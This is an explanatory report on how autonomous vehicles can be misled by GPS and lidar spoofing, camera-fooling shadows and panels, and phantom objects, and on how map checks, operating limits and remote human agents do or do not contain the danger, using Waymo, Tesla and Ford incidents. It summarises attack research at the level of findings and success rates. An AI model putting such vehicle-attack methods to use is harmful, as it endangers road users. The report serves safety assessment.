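Baidu's system used a Kalman filter, a standard method for merging uncertain measurements. The filter keeps a running estimate of the position and moves it part of the way towards each new reading. For a single direction, such as left and right, the step is

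new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate), where K = P / (P + R)

Here P is the variance of the old estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, and R is the variance of the reading. The system also calculates (reading − old estimate)² / (P + R) and treats the reading as an outlier if the result exceeds 3.841, which should happen for only about 5% of genuine readings.

The test can miss a false reading when the filter's own error has grown. Suppose, for illustration, that the GPS reading has a typical error of 20 centimetres and an attacker shifts it by 50. If the filter's typical error is 10 centimetres, the test gives 0.25 / 0.05 = 5, and the filter can discard the false reading. If the filter's error has grown to 20 centimetres, the test gives 0.25 / 0.08, or about 3.1. The reading passes, and because K is 0.5, the estimated position moves by 25 centimetres.

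Shen and colleagues calculated how far the strongest possible GPS spoofing could move a vehicle's estimated position. In 71% of their results, it moved by less than 50 centimetres. Leaving the road took more than 90 centimetres, and reaching the opposite lane took 2.4 metres. Fusion therefore resists GPS spoofing most of the time. But when the filter's estimate was uncertain, usually because of poor lidar matches and noisy signals, the false GPS could pull it so far that the filter began to reject its correct sensors, which the researchers call a take-over effect.

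An attacker cannot choose when such moments occur but can follow the car and wait for one. On six recorded drives, attacks lasting up to two minutes shifted the car's calculated position far enough to leave the road in at least 97% of attempts, and far enough to enter the opposite lane in at least 91.3%. Those figures use the best attack settings for each recording. With settings chosen in advance, the rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. The researchers replayed stored sensor data, so the percentages measure errors in the calculated position, not cars leaving the road.

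In the designs the team studied, the camera and lidar software detects obstacles, but the position estimate alone determines whether the car is in its lane, so working cameras would not have prevented the error. Shifting that estimate sideways by a metre would not remove a mapped stop sign, but it would steer the car out of its lane. A developer who relies on a map to catch sticker attacks therefore also depends on the position estimate, and its failure can be more serious than one missed sign.

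Two teams have since used cameras to close this gap. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared the car's calculated position in its lane with the lane lines detected by a camera. On recorded drives, this check caught every attack without a false alarm, and it then stopped the car in its lane. It also worked on a full-size test vehicle. The check needs painted lines, but only 15 of the 1,813 attack attempts in the recordings succeeded where there were no lines. *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar comparison on simulated drives and public data, and used it both to detect the attack and to correct the position.

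These defences make the safeguards circular, because the car uses its camera to check its position, its position to select the part of the map, and the map to check its camera. Shen and colleagues tested their defence against a separate attack on lane detection, and the car still stopped safely, but they excluded simultaneous attacks on position and lane detection because nobody had demonstrated such an attack.

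How much GPS spoofing matters also varies between companies. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, describes false GPS leading a car off the road only where GPS dominates the sensor fusion. AI Magazine's *How Waymo's Technology Works* (2025) reports that Waymo's advance mapping removes its reliance on GPS. Such a car depends more on matching lidar scans to its map, which researchers have also attacked.

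In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), Nagata, Koide and colleagues aimed a laser device at the lidar of a small ground vehicle. Erasing part of its scan shifted the calculated position by 4.2 to 8.4 metres, depending on which of three common algorithms the vehicle used. Adding false points produced errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. The attack worked best in open places, where most of the useful landmarks lie in one direction. Among buildings, the untouched part of the scan was enough to correct the match. The result does not carry over directly to a robotaxi because the test vehicle relied on lidar alone, and the researchers suggest adding an inertial sensor as one defence. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) reports causing the same kind of error by hiding key regions of the surroundings from the lidar, without any access to the sensor.

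### Cars that draw the map as they drive

Many cars have no stored lane-level map. Some use online map construction, in which a neural network turns images from cameras around the car into a map of the nearby road. Lou and colleagues name Mobileye, the Chinese carmakers XPeng and Li Auto, and the map suppliers TomTom and Baidu Maps among the companies that have adopted the technique. Tesla's Autopilot, as Shen and colleagues described it in 2023, detects lane lines to keep the car centred. This gives the car's position within its lane but not its location on a map.

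The live map usually contains lane dividers, road edges and crossings, but not traffic signs. Even if it included signs, it would be built from images from the same cameras the attacker is trying to fool, so it cannot expose a hidden or false stop sign. An ordinary navigation map may still supply speed limits.

Live maps can also be wrong about the road itself. Lou and colleagues found that the networks tend to draw roads as symmetrical, with one edge mirroring the other. They tested two networks on 100 scenes in which only one side of the road turned away, such as a fork or an exit. Without interference, one network drew 31 of the scenes as symmetrical and the other drew 60. The researchers then obscured the place where the edge began to turn, using a bright light or a printed panel at the roadside.

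| Test on 100 one-sided scenes | No attack | Bright light | Printed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner could not reach at least one destination | 27% | 44% | 44% |
| Planned path crossed the real road edge | 10% | 27% | 21% |

The attacks raised the rates of existing problems by up to 17 percentage points. On a test car in eight real scenes, the light removed the turn from the map every time and the panel did so seven times, although the network missed one of the eight turns even without interference. Making the map show a turn too early was harder. The light succeeded three times and the panel twice. In these tests, the researchers compared maps made from images taken at fixed points along the road. The car did not use the faulty maps to drive, and the effect faded once it had passed the light or panel.

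Adding lidar reduced the harm, but on one network that used both cameras and lidar, up to 27% of scenes still had an unreachable destination, and up to 18% had a path that crossed the road edge. Extra training on one-sided roads cut the share of scenes with unreachable destinations under attack by up to 11 percentage points.

A second attack, published in May 2026, looks less like tampering. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to search for ordinary-looking shadows and wet patches that make a network misdraw the road. On 100 scenes, the altered images cut the average number of road edges the network detected from 8.14 to 3.44 per scene, a 57.7% drop. In separate tests, they added about 1.9 false edges per scene. The researchers had full access to the network, and most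 of the evidence consists of edited images.

The researchers counted a planned path as corrupted if the planner rated it as worse than before. By that measure, the attack corrupted 96% of paths, but a much weaker attack corrupted 95%. The more useful results are that 52% of paths crossed a road edge when the attack removed edges, and that false edges made the planner stop short or swerve in 33% of scenes. Even without an attack, paths crossed an edge in 24% to 28% of the worst scenes. In a small trial on a closed road, the researchers drew rough versions of the patterns in chalk, and the network's errors went in the direction they had predicted.

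None of these tests used a production car. Lou and colleagues expect commercial systems to share the weakness, partly because the planners in those systems rarely check the live map they receive. They could check it against a stored map, which would work better for road edges than for signs because road edges change far less often. If an exit is on the stored map but missing from the live one, the live map is probably wrong.

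## Limiting where, when and how fast the vehicle drives

Operating limits can reduce the danger even where a stored map cannot help, as with a hidden pedestrian, as long as the limits do not depend on camera data.

### Who sets the limits and how the car obeys them

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits that define where a company may run driverless cars. In November 2025 it expanded Waymo's permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Waymo gave no date for opening the new territory. The company sets a smaller service area within the permitted area, and it can add its own limits on road type, speed, hours and weather.

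Waymo kept its public driverless rides off freeways until November 2025, when it began offering freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. On freeways, the cars keep to the posted limit, which was 65 mph on the route an early passenger described in FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*.

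The software can enforce a limit on location by planning routes that use only roads inside the geofence. Limits on conditions that can change during a trip, such as weather, are harder to enforce. If the weather moves outside the permitted range, a Level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

The operator can also stop the service. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo paused its service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon (Fortune, 2025). Stopping also has drawbacks. Nearly 1,600 Waymos froze for at least two minutes during that power cut, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a reprint of New York Times reporting from August 2026.

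### Limits that depend on the car's own sensors

Whether a limit protects against a perception attack depends on the information the software uses to enforce it.

| Limit | Information that enforces it | Could an altered scene defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence or excluded type of road | Stored map and the car's position | No |
| Speed cap set for a road | Stored map and the car's position | No |
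| Permitted hours | Clock | No |
| Closure ahead of a storm | Weather data from outside the car | No |
| Rain, fog or water on the road | The car's sensors | Yes |
| Road works missing from the map | The car's sensors | Yes |

GPS spoofing could undermine the geofence and the speed cap, but a sticker or a projection could not. The limit on road works is more exposed because the car has to see the traffic cones to know that it applies. An attack that hides the cones therefore keeps the car from applying the limit, and false cones could make it stop on an open road.

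Sensor-based limits also fail without an attacker. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, covers a flood on 20 April 2026. An empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but it kept going because its software did not treat the water as a reason to stop.

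Road works have been a more persistent problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April and entered planned freeway works. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the works, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company updated the software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

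The problem came back in the autumn, when eight Waymos entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company changed its operating scope to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones, according to *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026).

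An operator can keep its vehicles out of planned road works by entering published closures in the map. This fails when a crew starts early, moves the cones or never publishes the closure, and the vehicle then has only its sensors to detect the works. If a manufacturer claims that its vehicle "does not operate" in road works or heavy rain, an assessor should ask how the vehicle detects those conditions, because a limit that relies on the cameras is not independent of the system under attack.

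### What a lower speed buys

Two formulas show how much a speed cap helps:

stopping distance = v·t + v² / (2a)

impact energy = ½·m·v²

v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, a is the deceleration and m is the vehicle's mass. The table uses an assumed delay of half a second, a mass of 2,000 kg and a deceleration of 6 m/s², which matches the 15-metre braking distance from 30 mph in the 2023 simulation study. The last column shows what happens if the car first recognises an obstacle at a distance of 30 metres.

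| Speed | Stopping distance | Energy | Obstacle first recognised at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 16 m | 125 kJ | Stops 14 m short |
| 45 mph | 44 m | 405 kJ | Hits it at 29 mph |
| 65 mph | 85 m | 844 kJ | Hits it at 57 mph |

At 25 mph, a hidden stop sign need not cause a collision, because the car can still detect a pedestrian on the crossing and stop. At 45 mph, detecting the pedestrian at the same distance would be too late to prevent a serious crash. If a wet road halves the car's deceleration, its braking distance doubles at either speed.

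On a freeway, a sign that the vehicle misses is more likely to be one marking a closed ramp or lane. A passenger in one of the May incidents told the New York Times that his Waymo swerved through cones, accelerated to highway speed in the closed lane and wove past a truck and workers.

Speed has a less obvious effect on the traffic behind a phantom stop. Suppose the next driver follows one second behind, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. That driver hits the stopping car with a speed difference of 18 to 20 mph, whether both were travelling at 25, 45 or 65 mph. Once the car has stopped, the danger grows with speed, because a later driver who does not notice it arrives at full speed. In February 2024 a Ford on I-10 in San Antonio hit a stationary Honda at 74 mph and killed the Honda's driver, according to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal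 Crash Investigation*. A robotaxi that stopped in a freeway lane for a phantom would be exposed to the same kind of crash.

Crash records show the same pattern. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the insurer-funded US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged which crashes of Level 4 vehicles were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. The share was 14% when the Level 4 vehicle was stationary, 43% at 11 to 44 mph, and 55% at 45 mph or more, although the last group contained only 11 crashes.

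### Closing a road to the whole fleet

A robotaxi company owns its cars and controls the map they use, so it can close a street to all of them at once. Waymo did something similar on the day of the April flood, when it used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles out of places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. A company could respond to a perception attack the same way. If a passenger or the police reported an altered sign, it could route its cars around the street until someone had inspected the sign.

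A company can restrict driving only after someone notices the problem, and until then the rest of the fleet keeps driving with the same software. The first Phoenix incident was on 11 April, and five more cars drove past closure signs on 19 April, the day before Waymo's safety committee began its review. The seven Bay Area cars all entered the roadworks on one day, before the company restricted freeway driving on 19 May. A sign with an adversarial patch that fools one car will probably fool the next, so an attack could catch several cars before the company closes the street to its fleet.

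The flood restrictions also seem to have left gaps. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A phantom would be even harder to contain, because a projection that lasts half a second, unlike a sticker, leaves nothing for an inspector to find, and the attacker can repeat it on another street.

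Regulators can impose exclusions too. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California DMV amended Waymo's permit to ban driverless freeway driving, calling the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then suspended paid freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets, including those outside California (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

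This removed the whole class of road from driverless service. It is a much blunter measure than closing one street, but more reliable because it does not depend on knowing where the next closure will be. By 20 November Waymo had filed a recall but was still working on the remedy, as The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

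### Attacks inside the permitted area

A geofence does not protect a vehicle from an altered sign on a street it is allowed to use, and anyone can learn which streets those are by watching the vehicles. A shuttle on a fixed route passes the same signs every day, so an attacker knows where it will be. But its operator can inspect every sign on the route and keep the map current, which is much harder across a whole city.

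Waymo's growth has made that harder. Its fleet rose from about 700 cars early in 2025 to nearly 4,000 by August 2026, in 15 metropolitan areas. Franklin Trujillo, who leads its expansion, told the New York Times that software developed in one city increasingly works in the next without retraining. A weakness in that software would presumably be present in both cities. By moving onto freeways, Waymo also lost some of the protection of low speed, since a car at 65 mph has almost seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph.

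The same article shows how an operating limit can be too narrow for the event it is meant to cover. Before the Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco, Waymo agreed to restrict where riders could hail its cars, but cars still ended up in the crowded streets nearby. Stalled Waymos were blocking traffic more than two hours before the show began, some ran out of battery, and at least two drove over exploding fireworks. More than 100,000 people attended, and everyone knew the date and place in advance, so the company could have closed a larger area to its cars without relying on them to recognise a crowd.

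Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle specialist and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in the article that these cars often fail to recognise that they are in trouble. If he is right, a vehicle can leave its operating domain without knowing it, and a limit that depends on the vehicle's own judgment does not take effect in that case. Waymo replied that the rate of such cases was falling as it expanded. But the total number of incidents can still rise even if the rate per mile falls, because the fleet has grown more than fivefold.

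### Driver assistance outside its intended roads

Driver-assistance software often lets drivers use a system outside the conditions it was intended for. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and makes recommendations that it cannot enforce, has objected to this for years. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The following year the board asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla maintained that operating limits do not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where it is suitable. That agrees with SAE International's division of duties, but it lets drivers use the system on roads its makers never intended it for.

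Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise allow hands-free driving only on roads the companies have mapped in advance, mostly highways. Drivers can also use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on city streets. A false stop sign at a city junction can therefore affect a Tesla using that system, whereas BlueCruise's hands-free mode would not be available there.

Restricting where a system drives is not enough on its own. NTSB's *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026) covers the San Antonio crash and a second BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia a month later. The two crashes killed three people, and both happened on interstates, the kind of road BlueCruise is designed for. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. According to Collision Repair Mag, Ford had let drivers set the system's speed up to 20 mph above the posted limit and switch off automatic emergency braking. On a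 65 mph road, the extra 20 mph adds about 70% to the energy of an impact.

In March 2026 the board asked the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for partial automation that include maximum operating speeds, and called for changes to BlueCruise to reduce excessive speeding. Ford said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration" and pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol, according to Shepardson. It also said BlueCruise had no quality defects or equipment failures. Ford did not commit to a lower maximum speed in either statement.

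### What crash rates do not measure

An independent IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The researchers began with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were on private property, under manual driving or too minor to count as crashes, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police.

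Of the 159 crashes that passed, 64 involved driverless Waymos. The Waymos drove about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% fewer crashes, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

The judgments about police reports were subjective, though the researchers counted doubtful cases against the automated cars. As Domonoske noted in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, the human figure is fairly easy to beat because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. The study excluded freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver, and its data end before the incidents of 2026.

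Even a perfect comparison would reveal little about perception attacks. If none of those cars encountered an attack in 50 million miles, their crash rate would be the same whether they could resist every attack or none. If, hypothetically, there had been one attack every 10 million miles and each had caused a crash, the five crashes added to the 64 would have raised Waymo's rate to 1.38 per million miles, still 66% below the human rate. A low rate of past attacks also wouldn't predict a low rate in the future, because an attacker who finds a method that works can use it again.

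The study contains some evidence about false stops in ordinary traffic. If Waymo's cars often braked for things that were not there, other drivers should hit them from behind more often. The rate of these crashes was 40% lower than for human drivers, although this figure is based on 13 crashes and its confidence interval just includes no difference. Frequent phantom braking therefore seems unlikely on the city streets the study covered, but the study did not test whether the cars would stop for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road.

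## Asking a remote human for help

A driverless car can also meet something it cannot interpret on a road where it is allowed to drive, and it can then send a question to a remote worker. Most of what is publicly known about how this works comes from an inquiry by the US senator Edward Markey. On 3 February 2026 he wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which all develop driverless vehicles. All seven had replied by the end of March. Their letters describe how the companies intend their systems to work, but give much less evidence of how well they do.

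### One request from start to finish

The vehicle starts the exchange. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) says that Aurora's driverless trucks send a request when they encounter something like an unusual road closure. Waymo's cars have a lower threshold, according to its letter, and send a request when a scene is ambiguous and more context might help, even if the software could confidently continue without it. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as a check on whether the car is clean. Waymo's system sends each request to an available agent who is certified for that type of question.

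The agent sees the scene through the vehicle's sensors. Zoox's tool shows its staff what the vehicle detects and its planned next move. Motional's agents can use the outside cameras and sensors but have no view or sound from the cabin. An agent could often read a sign that the detector misses because it has a patch on it. A well-made false sign on an ordinary post would probably fool the agent too.

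A remote agent's answer can be as simple as yes or no. A Motional car typically stops and proposes a plan, and the agent approves it or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. Tesla's staff can also send commands, for example to move the car a short distance forwards or backwards, reboot its systems or change its destination.

The vehicle then decides whether to follow the advice. All seven companies told Markey that their software will not carry out a suggestion it judges unsafe. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

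Motional says its vehicles will not proceed if they detect an object in the planned path, whatever the remote agent suggests. This veto protects against bad or late advice, but it relies on the same perception system that an attack has fooled. If the car mistook a projected image of a pedestrian for a real one, it would refuse to proceed even if the agent recognised the projection and told it to go. If an attack hides a real pedestrian, the veto will not trigger, and the agent is the only remaining check, provided the car has asked for help.

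Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests for help before an agent replies, and that the car keeps making its own decisions while it waits. If an Aurora truck gets no reply, it is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. If the connection fails, the vehicles try to reach a minimal risk condition. Motional may send staff to a car that its agents cannot free remotely.

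### Remote driving at very low speed

Remote driving bypasses the veto to some degree, because a person controls the car's movement directly. Tesla is the only one of the seven that told Markey its staff may do this. In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The operator can take over only if the car is travelling at 2 mph or less and its software grants access, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph.

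Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the traffic lane. Waymo said on 17 February 2026 that its staff had used this only in training.

A remote driver could move a car past a phantom that its software refuses to pass, but the driver sees delayed video. Research cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven replies, suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph covers 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla did not tell the senator's office what its delay is.

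Aurora's trucks, by contrast, have no function for remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator, so neither the company's staff nor a hacker can remotely drive a stranded truck away.

### How far the car travels before an answer

The companies' figures for the delay between vehicle and staff vary widely. A dash means that the senator's report includes no figure.

| Company | One-way delay | Worst case |
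|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | — |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | — |
| Nuro | 200 ms | — |
| Motional | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | — |
| Zoox | — | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | None given | None given |

These figures cover only the time a signal takes to travel. The person also has to look at the scene, decide and reply, so the distance the car covers before it gets an answer is

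distance = speed × (delay to the agent + answering time + delay back)

Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average but does not give a number. The table below assumes that the person needs five seconds, that Waymo's delay is the same in both directions, and that the car does not slow down. The last column repeats the stopping distances calculated earlier for a dry road.

| Speed | Signal delay only, US centre | Signal delay only, centre abroad | Delay plus answer, US centre | Stopping distance |
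|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 3 m | 6 m | 59 m | 16 m |
| 45 mph | 6 m | 10 m | 107 m | 44 m |
| 65 mph | 9 m | 15 m | 154 m | 85 m |

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and Senator Markey's office objects to this partly because of the longer delay. At 25 mph, a car travels about 2 metres during the extra fifth of a second of round-trip delay, and 56 metres during the five seconds the agent takes to respond. Moving every agent to the United States would therefore hardly change what remote assistance can do about an attack. Markey's other objection, that these agents hold Philippine rather than American driving licences, bears more on whether their answers are right. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules.

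At every speed in the table, a car that kept going while waiting for an answer would travel much further than its stopping distance. Remote assistance is therefore useful only to a car that has already slowed or stopped. Waymo likewise says in its letter that requests are not designed to help avoid collisions in real time.

On 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, a nine-year-old girl ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo hit her. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). According to the NTSB, a remote agent called 911 and directed the car to the kerb only after the collision. The girl reported minor injuries.

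### Which attacks a remote human can affect

What matters most is whether the attack leaves the car uncertain or simply wrong.

| Effect of the attack | Would the car ask? | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a stop sign completely | No | Nothing |
| Changes the speed limit the car reads | Probably not | Nothing |
| Flashes a phantom for a split second | Only after braking, if at all | Clear the car to move on |
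| Makes a lane look blocked | Probably, once the car is stuck | Suggest a path, which the car may refuse |
| Makes the detector waver between two readings | Possibly | Read the sign correctly |

If a phantom lasted half a second, it would be gone and the car would already have braked before a remote agent could reply. The agent could then only shorten the time the car stands in the road, which still helps on a fast road.

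A false stop sign might not prompt the car to ask for help either. The car stops, finds the junction clear and drives on, as it would at a real sign.

A company could give its staff a chance to catch more attacks by making the car ask for help whenever its sources disagree, for instance when the camera detects a stop sign that is missing from the map. But most such signs may well be real, so agents would spend much of their time confirming ordinary roadside changes. The car would also depend more often on the agent being right.

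### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a remote agent answered a car's question incorrectly, although no one had tampered with the scene. Remote assistance should work best in this situation, when the car is stationary and uncertain and has sent a simple question.

Waymo's trouble with school buses had begun on 22 September 2025, when one of its cars in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past its extended stop arm, close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating around its schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused.

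In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, Waymo attributed some cars' driving on after stopping for a school bus to a software release of 20 August. The cars were designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how they predicted what other road users would do, and some stopped cars then calculated that they were in the bus's way. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The report does not attribute any of this to remote staff.

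The January incident happened eight weeks after that update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes it from video evidence. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

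The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

NTSB labels this account preliminary and gives no probable cause. It does not explain what the agent could see or why the agent answered no. Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither looks like a good explanation. The agent was in the United States, where Waymo's median delay is 150 milliseconds, and the bus was already displaying its signals when the car stopped for it, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown them too.

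Markey's office also argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice. It does, though the software may have worked as designed. If it checks the path for obstacles, an empty lane beside a school bus would pass the check. The software could also hardly overrule the agent about the bus's signals, because the request for help was about those signals.

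The recall could not have fixed this, because it stopped the software from deciding by itself to drive on. In January the software waited, then drove on because a person gave it a wrong answer. With enough questions, even careful staff will make such mistakes. Waymo says its cars pass safely through thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Suppose 1,000 of those led to a question and agents answered 99.5% correctly. Five cars a week would still get a wrong answer. Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car drives past a possible stop signal, but cars would then wait longer.

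The violations continued. NTSB added an Austin incident of 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). On 9 November NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The query should show how many of the later cases involved a remote agent, which would be important for judging this safeguard.

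Waymo could also have reduced the risk without relying on cameras or remote agents. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to route them away from school buses. Such routing would be an operating limit that an altered scene could not defeat.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Remote assistance can also fail when too many cars ask for help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

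CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reported that Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. Waymo later apologised for the difficulty city officials had in reaching the company.

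Suppose 300 cars ask for help at the same moment, all 70 of Waymo's agents are free, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The first 70 cars wait half a minute. The agents need five rounds to clear the backlog, so the last 20 cars wait two and a half minutes, and the average wait is 80 seconds. If each answer took a minute, every wait would double.

In steady conditions the same agents could handle 140 requests a minute. If 200 a minute kept arriving, the queue would grow by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request would wait more than four minutes for an agent.

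These numbers also raise a question about Waymo's account. If its cars had crossed those 7,000 signals evenly over five hours and asked for help at every one, they would have made about 23 requests a minute, a sixth of what the agents in the example could handle. So either the requests were bunched very closely together, each took far longer than 30 seconds, or something else slowed the replies.

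The phone network is one possible cause. CBS News reported that 5G service failed and the cars lost contact with their base, while Waymo told the city's supervisors that its system was overwhelmed. More agents would shorten a queue but could not help a car with no connection. Stalled cars also blocked one another. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff may have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

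Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo promised to update the software across its fleet to handle power cuts better, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

A single altered sign confuses only the cars that pass it, so it would not produce a queue like this. But all the cars share the same pool of agents, so one that stops at a phantom during a blackout could wait in the road for minutes for help that normally takes seconds. Waymo plans its staffing by city, time of day and expected trips, which works for ordinary demand but is least useful when cars across a whole city need help at once.

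### What the companies would not disclose

Markey asked how often vehicles call for help and how often the answer changes what they do. All seven companies refused to say. Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, and said the number of requests was not material because the software resolves most of them without an answer. May Mobility argued that comparisons could mislead because companies count requests differently. Tesla also cited trade secrets, and Nuro said that details could create security and privacy risks. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but not how many requests its vehicles make.

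Markey's office argues that cars that often need human guidance are less autonomous than their makers claim, and that the public should know this before the companies expand. It is especially worried by Tesla's silence because Tesla's staff can drive the cars remotely.

May Mobility has a point, since a request to check for litter should not count the same as one about a stop sign. But regulators could define categories of request. For perception attacks, the total number of requests matters less than how often a car asks for help when it has misread a sign, and how often the agent then answers correctly. Waymo already measures its agents' correctness and handling time. An independent audit in 2025 found that Waymo's remote assistance followed an industry code of practice, but Waymo's letter does not include an error rate from the audit.

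Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, so records for a particular attack should exist too. A company that cites remote staff in its reply to a disclosure could use such records to show whether the affected car requested help, what the request was and how the agent answered.

### Rules for remote staff

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance and called for clear safety benchmarks before the companies expand further. After the San Francisco power cut, Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

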